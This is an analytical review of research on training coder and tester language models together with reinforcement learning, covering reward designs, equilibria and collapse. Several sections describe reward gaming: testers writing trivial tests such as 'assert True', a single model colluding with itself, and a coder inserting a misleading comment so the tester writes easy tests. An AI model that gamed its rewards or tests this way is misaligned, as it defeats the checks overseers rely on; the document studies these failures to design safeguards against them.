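A model that has just solved a task may also write better tests for it. *TEX* (2026) describes a system in which several agents fix the same bug and run their tests on each other's fixes. The paper starts from the hypothesis that agents write better tests when they also write a fix, because understanding the fix helps them see what to test. For example, a coder that has just added a line to remove duplicates has a reason to test the input [5, 5, 3].

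Skills can also transfer between roles, though perhaps in only one direction. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to check its own solutions also made it better at producing them. On several benchmarks, the improvement was about as large as from ordinary training. Training the model to produce solutions did not make it a better checker. This agrees with the CURE run in which a model trained only on writing code did not learn to write accurate tests. The coder therefore probably gains more from shared weights than the tester does, although judging a solution differs somewhat from writing a test.

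### Interference and specialisation

Sharing weights can also hurt performance. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a single adapter to write programs, choose the better of two programs and repair failing ones. They trained a second model only to write programs. After five rounds, the three-task model solved 77.1% of HumanEval problems, while the single-task model solved 79.6%, the same as before training. The three-task model had also drifted about 34 times as far from the original model as the single-task model had, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The average length of its training solutions had fallen from 185 tokens to 95.

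The accuracy gap is about four problems out of 164, based on one run of each kind, and the three-job model received more updates. None of its three jobs was writing tests. One was choosing between two programs, which takes a one-letter answer. A list of assert statements is much more like a program, so coding and test writing may interfere with each other less. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving each role its own adapter on a shared base model. ACE already does this, which avoids most of the overhead of a second model.

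Using separate models also lets each one specialise. In *ExecCritic*, one copy of Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B writes tests for a reported bug and another copy repairs the code. Without a tester, the untrained repairer fixed 61.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Adding tests from an untrained copy lowered this to 57.3%. Training only the tester raised it to 64.1%, and training both copies raised it to 72.6%. These figures don't show whether one model trained in both roles would have done worse.

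Two copies of one checkpoint also start with the same misconceptions. If the model takes "second largest" to mean the second-last item of the sorted list, both copies will expect 5 from [5, 5, 3]. *ExecCritic* acknowledges that its tester and repairer can misinterpret an issue in the same way, even though the tester never sees the patch and the repairer cannot edit the tests. Different rewards will gradually make the copies diverge, but they correct a misconception only if some trusted test or solution contradicts it.

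Coding agents in everyday use already write both code and tests, but their own tests are a poor safeguard. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests on real software projects. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. Agents completed 51% of the chains on average, and 59% when they were told after each failed request that verification had failed and were given one chance to repair the code. The verification used hidden tests taken from the projects' histories, so the experiment shows the value of a trusted check, which a second model might not provide.

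### Code-A1 lets the tester read the code

The main attraction of two models, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the tester can safely do white-box testing, which means writing tests with sight of the candidate program. Each training step of Code-A1 works as follows:

1. The coder writes eight programs for a task.
2. For each program, the tester reads the task and the program, then writes eight suites of five tests. The prompt labels the program "Buggy Code", whether or not it has a bug.
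3. The system runs every test input on a reference solution. A test is valid if it runs, doesn't repeat another test in its suite and has the right expected output. If only the expected output is wrong, the system corrects it and keeps the test, but doesn't count it as valid.
4. Each program runs on the suites written for it. It also runs on tests from the *Mistake Book*, a store of tests that earlier programs for the same task failed.

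Let $p$ be the share of new tests that a program passes, and $v$ the share of valid tests in a suite. If the Mistake Book has no tests for the task yet, the rewards are

$$R_C = p, \qquad R_T = \tfrac12 v + \tfrac12(1-p)$$

For the coder, $p$ is an average over the eight suites written for its program. Suppose the tester reads program C, which sorts the list without removing duplicates. The tester writes four correct tests, two of which C fails, and a fifth test whose expected output for [6, 6, 2] is 6. The system corrects the expected output to 2, and C fails this test too because it returns 6. Then $v=0.8$ and $p=0.4$, so the suite scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The tester loses validity credit for its wrong prediction but still gets credit for finding a useful input.

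Once the Mistake Book contains tests for the task, the coder's reward becomes the average of $p$ and $h$, the share of stored tests that its program passes. The tester's second term becomes $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(h-p+1)$, which is meant to penalise new tests that are easier than the stored ones. But all eight suites in a group test the same program, so they share the same $h$, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group average. This leaves the reward for breaking the program with half its previous weight relative to validity.

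Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct for 111 steps on 9,688 hard tasks. The tester first learned the assert format by imitation. The table shows the coder's average percentage accuracy on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. In the self-play baseline, one model writes both the code and the tests.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
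| Human-written tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One-model self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scores highest at every model size, beating self-play by 1.07, 1.48 and 0.33 points. At the two smaller sizes, it beats the human-written tests by even less. The label "human-written" is doubtful because the tests come from KodCode, which its creators describe as a synthetic dataset, so a language model probably wrote many of them.

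The comparison with self-play changes more than the number of models. The self-play tester saw only the task description, because Wang and colleagues expected a single model to exploit sight of the code. They also ran a version of Code-A1 whose tester could not see the code, though only at 1.5B. With that run, the four possible combinations look like this:

| 1.5B coder's average | Tester sees only the task | Tester also sees the code |
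|---|---|---|
| One model | 55.88 | no reported run |
| Two models | 55.00 | 56.95 |

Two models scored lower than one (55.00 against 55.88) when the test generator could not see the code. The advantage of Code-A1 therefore seems to come from white-box access, which added 1.95 points, and not from using separate models. More than two thirds of that gain came from HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 problems, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs, so it is uncertain even whether one model is better than two without white-box access.

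If one model really is better under black-box testing, transfer between the roles could be the reason, but so could the way the systems score programs. Self-play runs all eight programs on all the generated tests, so GRPO compares programs that were run on the same tests. Code-A1 generates new tests for each program, so a wrong program can score higher than others because its tests happened to be easy. The version whose test generator can't see the code may have kept this drawback while losing the benefit of targeted tests.

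The testers were also close. Both training methods improved test accuracy, and Code-A1's was 1.2 to 3.7 points higher when each tester wrote five tests. But self-play's mutation score was 1.4 to 2.5 points higher across all three model sizes, so black-box self-play evidently did not produce trivial tests.

Wang and colleagues also compare Code-A1 with CURE, which trains a single model. The 7B version of Code-A1 averaged 70.72, while CURE's 14B model averaged 68.05. This is weak evidence about whether two models work better than one, because Code-A1 started from a code-specialised version of Qwen2.5 that scored 68.35 before this training, already above CURE's 14B model.

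White-box testing also has a risk that doesn't depend on rewards, because a model that sees faulty code can apparently take its wrong output as correct. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write programs for three Python benchmarks and kept the faulty programs that failed at most half of the reference tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

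This fits the hypothesis behind *TEX*, since understanding a correct fix may help a tester, while reading a faulty one misleads it. In Code-A1, the reference solution reduces this harm by correcting the expected outputs. The code can still lead the tester to miss important inputs, but training rewards inputs that make the program fail. Without a reference solution, the 1.95-point benefit of white-box access could shrink or turn into a loss.

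### Would a single model collude with itself?

Wang and colleagues argue that a single model with sight of its own code would collude, writing trivial tests because its gain as coder outweighs its loss as tester. They cite earlier work on reward tampering but report no run in which this happened. The claim can be checked with their reward formulas, assuming that all tests are valid and the Mistake Book is empty:

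| Tests | Coder's reward | Tester's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, the program passes all | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The program fails half | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| The program fails all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A model that maximised the sum of the two roles' rewards would favour trivial tests because of the validity reward. With weight $\alpha$ on validity, the sum is $1+\alpha p$. At $\alpha=0$ it is the same for easy and hard tests, and the two roles' rewards are strictly opposed. Stored tests weaken the incentive but don't remove it, because the sum becomes $\tfrac34+\tfrac34h+\tfrac14p$, which still grows as the new tests get easier.

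But GRPO compares programs with other programs, and test suites with other suites, so it doesn't maximise the sum. For example, a group might have eight suites for one program, four of them trivial and four in which the program fails half the tests. The trivial suites get a reward of 0.5 and the harder ones 0.75, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.125. That gives the trivial suites an advantage of −1 and the harder ones +1, so training makes trivial tests less likely. The coder's reward isn't used in this calculation, even if the same weights produced the code.

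The gradients show what is missing. For a task $Q$, let one model $\pi$ write a program $C$ and then a suite $T$. Here $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change in the weights that makes an answer more likely. Maximising the sum of the rewards would follow

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_C+R_T)\,\nabla\log\pi(C\mid Q)+(R_C+R_T)\,\nabla\log\pi(T\mid Q,C)\big]$$

Scoring each role separately follows something closer to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_C\,\nabla\log\pi(C\mid Q)+A_T\,\nabla\log\pi(T\mid Q,C)\big]$$

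where $A_C$ and $A_T$ are the advantages within each role's own group. Collusion by easy tests needs the term $R_C\,\nabla\log\pi(T\mid Q,C)$, which raises the probability of tests that gave the coder a high reward. The second expression doesn't contain it. Updating shared weights for one role does affect the other, but nothing in these rewards steers that side effect towards easier tests.

White-box access gives the coder another way to increase its reward. The tester's prompt includes the coder's program, so the coder gets a higher reward if its code leads the tester to write easy tests. A misleading comment saying that the input never contains duplicates might be enough. This can happen with either one model or two, and in both cases the tester's own reward works against it.

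The case for separating the models is therefore weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest, at least when each role has its own reward and its own comparison group. A white-box self-play run would show whether their set-up needs separate models. Collusion is a more serious risk when a system rewards the code and the tests together as one long answer. Rewarding the coder only with ground-truth tests, as CURE's main training does, removes the risk.

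### ReVeal puts both roles in one attempt

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write both code and tests in a single continuous attempt. The model writes a program and then writes tests for it. A tool runs them and returns the results, which the model uses to write a better program, and the cycle repeats. The model always sees the code when it writes the tests, because the code appears earlier in the same text.

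ReVeal keeps the rewards honest with trusted information. Its training tasks, 11,151 problems from TACO, come with both ground-truth tests and reference solutions. There are three kinds of reward:

- The whole attempt earns up to 5 points for the share of ground-truth tests that the final program passes, plus or minus 1 for its format.
- The first program earns the share of ground-truth tests it passes, and each later program earns its improvement over the one before.
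- Each set of tests earns the share of its tests that a reference solution passes.

In ReVeal, the reward for correct tests goes only to the tests. An ordinary algorithm would pass each reward back to everything written earlier in the attempt, so a program would earn credit for the tests that followed it. ReVeal gives the reward for an improved program to that program and to the tests just before it, since they may have prompted the improvement.

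Suppose the first program passes 60% of the ground-truth tests. The model then writes five tests, four of them correct, and one exposes the program's failure to remove duplicates. The second program passes all the ground-truth tests. The whole attempt earns 6 points. The first program adds 0.6 for its pass rate, the tests add 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for the improvement, and the second program adds 0.4. Trivial but correct tests could have earned the 1 point for correctness, but they probably wouldn't have led to the improvement or to the full 6 points.

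Jin and colleagues describe the reverse of the collusion in the Code-A1 paper. If the model's code were also rewarded when the tester correctly judged whether a program works, the model could write obviously wrong programs that are easy to judge. They use gradient equations to show why their assignment rule prevents this, but they don't report any run in which the collusion happened without the rule.

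The main experiment started from DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model already trained on mathematics, and allowed at most three turns per attempt during training. The baseline learned from ground-truth tests to write a single program without revising it. The results below are percentages.

| | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on code | 31.1 | 18.5 |
| Single-program baseline | 32.8 | 21.0 |
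| ReVeal, first program | 34.8 | 22.3 |
| ReVeal, up to 8 turns | 37.7 | 30.4 |
| ReVeal, up to 25 turns | 38.7 | 33.6 |

ReVeal's first program also beat the baseline's, by 2.0 and 1.3 points. Learning to test and revise may have improved its first attempts. Most of the advantage on CodeContests came from revision, which uses more computation. The accuracy of the generated tests rose from about 50% early in training to nearly 88%, and revision never turned a correct program into a wrong one in these evaluations. The pattern was similar for a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On LiveCodeBench, the baseline scored 39.0%, while ReVeal scored 40.6% with its first program and 44.5% after eight turns.

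Jin and colleagues also paired trained and untrained models in the two roles. On LiveCodeBench, with eight turns, the results were:

| | Untrained tester | Trained tester |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained coder | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| Trained coder | 36.8 | 37.7 |

Training the coder helped more than training the tester, adding 3.9 to 5.0 points compared with 0.9 to 2.0. Training the tester also kept revision from breaking correct programs. With the untrained tester, revision broke 1.3% of the trained coder's correct programs.

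ReVeal is good evidence that one model can learn to test code it has just written without the tests becoming worthless, provided that trusted tests and solutions determine the rewards. It doesn't show that one model is better than two, because Jin and colleagues did not train a separate tester with the same rewards. It also leaves open how much the code biases the tests. During training, the system runs a test on the candidate program only if a reference solution passes it. After training there is no such filter, and the model has to predict the correct output with its own faulty program in the context, which is the situation Konstantinou and colleagues studied.

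## How can the pair earn reward with useless tests?

ReVeal's tests stayed useful because trusted tests and solutions determined the rewards. With weaker supervision, the coder and tester can find easier ways to earn reward. Treating them as players in a game helps show which of these they could settle into. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither player can earn more by changing only its own choice. Training can also go wrong without reaching an equilibrium. It can stall, when a better choice exists but the algorithm gets no signal that leads towards it, or cycle, when each player keeps changing in response to the other. The analysis also applies when one model plays both roles, provided that each role has its own reward and comparison group. This separation removes the direct incentive to collude.

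### Rewarding agreement

Suppose the coder and tester each earn 1 if the program passes the test and 0 if it fails. In the task of finding the second-largest value, program A removes duplicates and program C does not.

| Both players earn | [1, 2, 3] gives 2 (weak) | [5, 5, 3] gives 3 (good) | [5, 5, 3] gives 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coder writes A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The coder writes C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

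All four cells with a 1 are equilibria, because neither player can earn more than 1. The program is wrong in two of them. The weak test is also the safest choice for the tester. If the coder writes A with probability $p$, the good test earns $p$ on average and the wrong test earns $1-p$, while the weak test always earns 1. Fan and colleagues point out the extreme case, `assert True`, which passes without calling the program. Once the tester writes only such tests, every program and every test gets the same reward, so the rewards give GRPO no signal for updating either player.

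A mutation reward gives the weak test less credit than the good test because the weak test catches fewer altered copies of A. But the wrong test can still earn this credit when paired with C. If the mutation tool changes C to return the third-last item, the altered copy returns 3 for [5, 5, 3] and fails the test, which expects 5. In ZeroCoder, removing the mutation reward erased nearly all of the 7B model's gain, so the reward evidently helps even though it can't detect this kind of error.

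In Sol-Ver, Lin and colleagues require tests to have varied expected outputs, a narrower remedy aimed at programs that always return the same value. If three tests expect True and two expect False, a program that always returns True fails Sol-Ver's requirement to pass every test, but would still earn 0.6 if the reward were the share of tests passed. Varied outputs don't guarantee difficult inputs, though. For example, C passes both a test with input [1, 2, 3] and expected output 2 and a test with input [4, 6, 9] and expected output 6.

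Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the drift towards tests that accept everything "permissiveness collapse". Their system, CoVer, trains one model in both roles and uses ground-truth tests to prevent it. Let $y$ be the share of ground-truth tests that a program passes, and let $e$ be 1 if the program passes the generated test and 0 otherwise. The test's reward is

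$$R = \begin{cases} I(e;y) & \text{if } \mathrm{Cov}(e,y) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The mutual information $I(e;y)$ measures how much a generated test's result reveals about a program's quality. The covariance condition requires that better programs tend to pass. A test earns zero if every program passes it or every program fails it, because its result then reveals nothing about quality.

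On the five programs and six tests used earlier, with the four correct tests as ground truth, CoVer's rule gives 0.40 to each of the two tests that expose bugs and zero to the rest. If the coder writes only the three wrong programs, those two tests and the wrong test that C passes each get 0.17. CoVer can therefore still reward a wrong test, but it gives nothing to the test that no program passes, which would get the highest reward under CURE's rule.

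There is little evidence of an actual collapse. Nunez and Najafirad retrained their 7B model with the simpler reward from CURE's ablation, which requires only that all correct programs pass the test. Average code accuracy over five benchmarks was 33.9%, compared with 35.9% for CoVer, 33.5% for a model trained only to write code and 30.2% before training. Two full CoVer runs differed by 0.6 points, so the two-point loss is probably real. The simpler reward removed most of the benefit of training a tester, but the model still improved on its starting point. These figures measure the code, so they don't show whether the tests became trivial. Wang and colleagues warn of the same incentive in the CURE paper, but their ablation also shows drift rather than collapse.

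### Rewarding failures

If the tester instead earns 1 when the program fails, and the coder earns 1 when it passes, the tester no longer benefits from weak tests. The table shows the tester's reward, and the coder's reward is 1 minus that.

| The tester earns | [5, 5, 3] gives 3 (good) | [5, 5, 3] gives 5 (wrong) | [6, 1, 4] gives 1 (impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coder writes A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
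| The coder writes C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the tester has only the good and the wrong test, the players cycle. The coder moves from C to A under the good test, the tester then switches to the wrong test, the coder returns to C, and the tester returns to the good test. In the only equilibrium, both players choose between their two options at random with equal probability, so the coder is wrong half the time.

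The impossible test ends the cycle. Neither program returns 1 for [6, 1, 4], so the tester always earns the reward, and the coder can pass only by guessing which wrong value the test will expect. This is a true equilibrium, and it leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from because every program earns 0 and every test earns 1.

Checking tests against a reference solution removes this equilibrium. Once wrong expected outputs earn nothing, or the system corrects them, one player has a reason to change in every pairing that includes C. The coder has a reason to switch to A when the test is good, and the tester has a reason to write the good test when the current one is weak. ATGen and Code-A1 both use a reference solution this way.

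Code-A1 (Wang and colleagues) varied $\alpha$, the weight on validity in the tester's reward, for the 1.5B models, and judged the tester by the product of its test accuracy and mutation score. At the usual setting of $\alpha=0.5$, the product was 7.14% (27.05% × 26.41%). With no weight on validity, it fell to 3.94%, slightly below the 4.35% of a tester trained only by imitation. The tester's choices also became much more random, and the coder's training became unstable.

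In this run, the system still corrected wrong expected outputs before running the coder's programs. The tester had no incentive to get the outputs right, but it gained nothing from wrong ones, so the run doesn't show the impossible-test equilibrium. In another ablation, the tester wrote only inputs and the reference solution supplied every output. Test accuracy dropped to 11.2%, below the untrained model's 16.3%, but the coder's average score hardly changed, at 56.59 compared with 56.95. Asking the tester to predict outputs therefore matters mainly if someone wants to use it later without a reference solution.

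When the tester's reward depended only on whether its tests were valid, however easy they were, the tester converged on trivial tests. The coder's reward rose, but the coder could no longer learn enough from the tests. This is the clearest report of trivial tests taking over in a coder–tester system.

Code-A1 also fixes the number of tests that count at five per suite. Without this rule, a single valid test that the program fails would earn the full reward of 1, while a suite of five valid tests, three of which the program fails, earns only 0.8, so a tester free to choose would settle on one test. A tester might also write hundreds of tests to raise the chance that some expose a bug. The rule removes both incentives in principle, but the published ablations don't vary the number of tests, so its practical effect is unknown.

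A reference solution doesn't stop the tester from using inputs that the task doesn't allow. For the list [5], which has no second-largest value, a reference program may return negative infinity, while an equally good program that removes duplicates and sorts will crash. The test "[5] gives negative infinity" meets all of Code-A1's conditions for validity, because the reference program runs and returns the expected value. The tester then earns reward when a correct program fails, and the coder can pass the test only by copying what the reference program happens to do. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* assumes that inputs satisfy the task's constraints, so its analysis doesn't cover this case. Checking inputs matters even more in ACE, by Huang and colleagues, because its tester writes only inputs.

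*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes a single model that plants bugs in correct programs and learns to repair them. A planted bug counts only if the program still runs and fails at least one unit test, and the model is penalized for invalid bugs. Even valid bugs can become unhelpful, because with only unit tests as a guide, they could drift away from realistic ones. The paper proposes tying the generator to a set of reference bugs to address this.

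### When every result is the same

When every program in a group passes or every program fails, training has usually stalled without reaching an equilibrium. Suppose all eight sampled programs are copies of C and the test is [5, 5, 3] with expected output 3. The coder would earn more by writing A, so this is not an equilibrium. But none of the samples is A, so all eight earn the same reward and their advantages are zero.

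Stalls become more common as either model wins more consistently. If programs pass independently with probability $p$, all eight in a group get the same result with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$. This is under 1% at $p=0.5$, but 43% at 0.9 and 66% at 0.95. The figures are the same when the tester wins 90% or 95% of the time.

Most systems respond by selecting better data. CoVer leaves a task out of a role's update if all of that role's rewards on the task are equal. For each task, Code-A1 updates the tester only on the suites for the program whose suites vary most in reward. Ruan and colleagues ask for tests that at least one program passes and at least one fails. These rules avoid wasted updates, but they can't supply a correct program if the coder never samples one.

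They can also discard the test that would help the coder most. If the coder writes only programs C and E, both fail the good test ([5, 5, 3] with expected output 3) and the impossible one. The two tests then have identical results in the passing matrix, so a rule that requires mixed results removes both. CoSPlay, by Hu and colleagues, replaces tests that every program passes but keeps tests that every program fails, because these may expose a shared bug. This keeps the good test, but also the impossible one. Distinguishing them requires trusted information or a new program that passes one of them.

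### Fixing one bug and bringing back another

Reliable tests still leave room for a cycle. C fails on duplicates but handles negative numbers, and program D does the reverse.

| Program | [5, 5, 3] gives 3 | [−4, −1, −3] gives −3 |
|---|---|---|
| C | fails | passes |
| D | passes | fails |
| A | passes | passes |

If the tester concentrates on duplicates, the coder can earn full reward by switching from program C to program D. The tester then switches to negative numbers, and the coder can go back to C. This cycle is not an equilibrium as long as program A is available, because A passes both tests and the coder has no reason to switch away from it. The cycle lasts only while correct programs are too rare in the samples for training to reinforce them.

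Code-A1's reward encourages the tester to concentrate in this way. Against C, a suite of five valid tests that all contain duplicates earns 1, while a more varied suite in which only one test exposes the bug earns 0.6. In a published example that fits this calculation, the coder's program was supposed to find all unique triplets with a given sum but returned some triplets twice. It passed both the supplied tests and the untrained tester's tests. After training, the tester wrote eight tests, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with target 0. These are good tests for this bug, but all eight use repeated numbers and a target of 0, so they check little else. Code-A1 removes only exact repeats within a suite, and these eight tests all differ.

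CoVer deals with repetition more thoroughly. The model writes 32 tests, and the system discards 16, starting with invalid tests and then those that share an input or a pattern of passes and failures with another test. Without this step, average code accuracy fell from 35.9% to 34.3%.

Code-A1's own remedy is to replay old failures from its Mistake Book. Suppose the stored test contains negative numbers and the new test contains duplicates. The coder's reward averages the two pass rates, so C and D each earn 0.5 and only A earns 1. Swapping one bug for the other no longer raises the reward. Each stored test has a counter that goes up when a program fails the test and down when a program passes it, and Code-A1 deletes the test when the counter reaches zero. After that, the bug can return if the tester no longer writes a test for it.

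Without the Mistake Book, the 1.5B coder's accuracy on HumanEval+ fell from 72.69% to 69.66%, or about five of the 164 problems. Its average over three benchmarks fell by 1.17 points, although its MBPP+ score rose slightly. The tester's combined score fell only slightly, from 7.14% to 6.99%. Wang and colleagues conclude that replay prevents the coder from forgetting earlier fixes.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment leaves little time for a cycle on any one task. With 9,688 tasks and 256 per step, the 111 steps cover each task about three times, and replay starts only at step 38. The coder might have benefited simply from seeing more tests per task. Wang and colleagues also report that the numbers of tests entering and leaving the Mistake Book converged, which they call a dynamic balance. But a coder that brings back one old bug for every bug it fixes would also make these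 numbers equal, so their convergence doesn't establish an equilibrium in the game. Following individual tests over a longer run would show whether the same bugs keep returning.

### Collapses seen in training

The most complete collapses come from systems other than coder–tester pairs. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, rewarding each answer that matched the majority of 32 samples. On the DAPO collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate test problems rose for about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

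Here the useless behaviour is an equilibrium in a strong sense, because if every sample gives the same answer, any sample that changes its answer loses its reward, even if the new answer is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned full reward because all the other samples also answered 0.

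Three remedies worked for Shafayat and colleagues. Holding out 1% of the problems, with correct answers, was enough to tell when to stop training near the peak. Taking the majority answers once from the original model, and never updating them, kept training stable with similar accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems avoided the collapse for three passes through the data. Fixed answers work because the source of the reward no longer changes during training, much as when a tester is frozen.

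Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested validity checks in a setting closer to code in *Survive or Collapse*. A 4-billion-parameter model played both a proposer, which writes a Python program and an input, and a solver, which predicts the output. The check, or gate, admitted a task to training only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. They also varied the rewards. The solver earned reward either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other samples. The proposer earned reward for tasks the solver got wrong, judged by either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The table shows the solver's final accuracy, which was about 14% before training.

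| Solver's reward | Proposer's reward uses | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% |
| True output | Claimed output | not run | 0.6% |
| Agreement | True output | 67% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the gate, the solvers rewarded for agreement converged on shared wrong answers. Those rewarded for the true output also failed, because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number, so even the "true" output was unreliable. In a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy, but those rewarded for agreement still got worse.

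The gate had to be strict. When it let through 5% of invalid tasks, accuracy stayed at 67%, but the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65% when the gate let through 20% of invalid tasks, but only 0.4% at 40%. The reward may therefore stop tracking correctness long before test scores fall. Even with the strict gate, learning eventually levelled off. By the end of training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the model had used up the stored ones. Letting through up to 20% of invalid tasks did not raise that share, and Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the narrow range of difficulty that suits the solver, not to the gate.

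This is strong evidence for validity checks, but a coder–tester system can't directly copy the check Pu and colleagues used. Their proposer supplies a program, so running it gives the correct output. A tester that starts from a written task has no such program unless someone supplies a reference solution.

Code models can also collapse without coder–tester reinforcement learning. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes four models that were repeatedly retrained on their own output. By the fifth round, all four scored close to zero on LiveCodeBench.

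Published coder–tester runs show milder damage, but most of them had a reference solution or ground-truth tests to constrain the rewards. ZeroCoder can train without either, but its runs lasted only 150 steps, which is too short to rule out a later collapse. Shafayat and colleagues' model was still improving at that point, though the comparison is rough because their steps used only 16 problems each. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a study of majority-vote rewards, calls the question of when label-free training works unsettled.

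## What happens when code and tests misread the task alike?

A tester can earn reward with a test that checks nothing, such as `assert True`, but a coder and a tester can also go wrong without exploiting the reward. Suppose both overlook the word "distinct" in "the second largest distinct value". The coder sorts the list and returns the second-last item. The tester chooses [8, 8, 6], a sensible input for exposing careless code, and expects 8 instead of 6. The test is specific and many wrong programs fail it, but because of the shared misreading, programs that ignore "distinct" pass and correct programs fail.

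The remedies for reward gaming don't help when code and tests share a misreading. A mutation reward can still give credit to a test based on that misreading. Separate rewards for the two roles only remove an incentive to collude, and both can misread the task in the same way without colluding.

### A misreading can outvote the right answer

Suppose the coder writes six programs. Two are correct, and the other four ignore the word "distinct" in the task. The tester writes five tests, two of which misread the task in the same way.

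| | [1, 2, 3] gives 2 | [7, 2, 9, 4] gives 7 | [5, 5, 3] gives 3 | [8, 8, 6] gives 8 (wrong) | [4, 9, 9] gives 9 (wrong) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Four misreading programs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Three of the five tests are correct, so test accuracy is 60%. But a misreading program passes two of the three correct tests and both wrong ones, which makes the reward margin negative:

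$$\mu = 0.6\cdot\tfrac13-0.4\cdot 1=-0.2$$

Hu and colleagues show that the margin is positive only if test accuracy exceeds $p_{00}/(1-p_{01}+p_{00})$. That threshold is 75% here, compared with 14% for the typical pass rates used earlier.

All three selectors choose the misreading. Under MaxPass it wins by 4 passed tests to 3, and under CodeT by 4 × 4 = 16 to 2 × 3 = 6. With the same settings as before ($\beta_0=\alpha=10$), B4 scores the misreading about 570,000 times higher than the correct reading. The ratio is this large because B4 assumes that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and under the correct reading, four wrong programs each pass two wrong tests.

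In ZeroCoder, each program that misreads the task would then get an advantage of +0.71 and each correct one −1.41. The filter that ZeroCoder applies before training wouldn't remove the task, because the matrix has two different rows and so has rank 2, the minimum needed to keep a task.

More tests make the wrong choice more likely. If the tester keeps writing independent tests in these proportions, a program based on the misreading beats a correct one about 82% of the time with 16 tests and more than 99% of the time with 100.

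An average margin can hide such tasks. If 90 of 100 tasks have a margin of 0.32 and the other 10 have this margin of −0.2, the average is still 0.27. Going from 16 tests to 100 then raises the overall chance that a correct program beats a wrong one from about 89% to 90%, but on the ten misread tasks it lowers that chance from 11% to less than 1%.

### How the majority reading could spread

A selector makes this mistake once, but training can reinforce it. The following model only illustrates how that might happen, and its numbers don't come from any experiment.

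Take a single task with two readings, and let $x$ be the share of programs that follow the wrong one. Assume that the same share of tests follows it, and that every test uses an input on which the readings disagree. A misreading program then passes a share $x$ of the tests, and a correct program passes $1-x$. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the misreading by $e$ to the power of the difference in reward, then

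$$\frac{x_{\text{new}}}{1-x_{\text{new}}}=\frac{x}{1-x}\,e^{\,x-(1-x)}$$

The exponent is positive when $x$ is above one half, so whichever reading starts with a majority becomes more common. As it does, the difference in reward grows and the change speeds up.

Now suppose that a share $a$ of the reward comes from trusted tests that cover the disputed input. The misreading earns $(1-a)x$ and the correct reading earns $(1-a)(1-x)+a$. The misreading therefore grows only if

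$$x>\frac{1}{2(1-a)}$$

The table shows what happens to a misreading that starts at 60%.

| Share of reward from trusted tests | The misreading grows if its share exceeds | Share after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 49% |
| 0.5 | never grows | 6% |

So a modest amount of trusted reward can reverse the drift if the trusted tests include an input like [5, 5, 3]. If they contain only inputs like [1, 2, 3], code written to either reading passes them. The threshold then stays at one half however large $a$ is, and the trusted reward only slows the drift. Curated collections typically have three to five tests per question, so they could easily lack an input that separates the two readings.

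In this model, a separate tester helps only if it reads the task correctly often enough. If the code generator and the tester learn at the same speed, both settle on the misreading whenever the share of programs that follow it and the share of tests that follow it average more than one half. For example, if 70% of the programs and 40% of the tests follow the misreading, the average is 55%. The programs at first move towards the correct reading, but the tests move towards the misreading faster, and eventually both settle on it.

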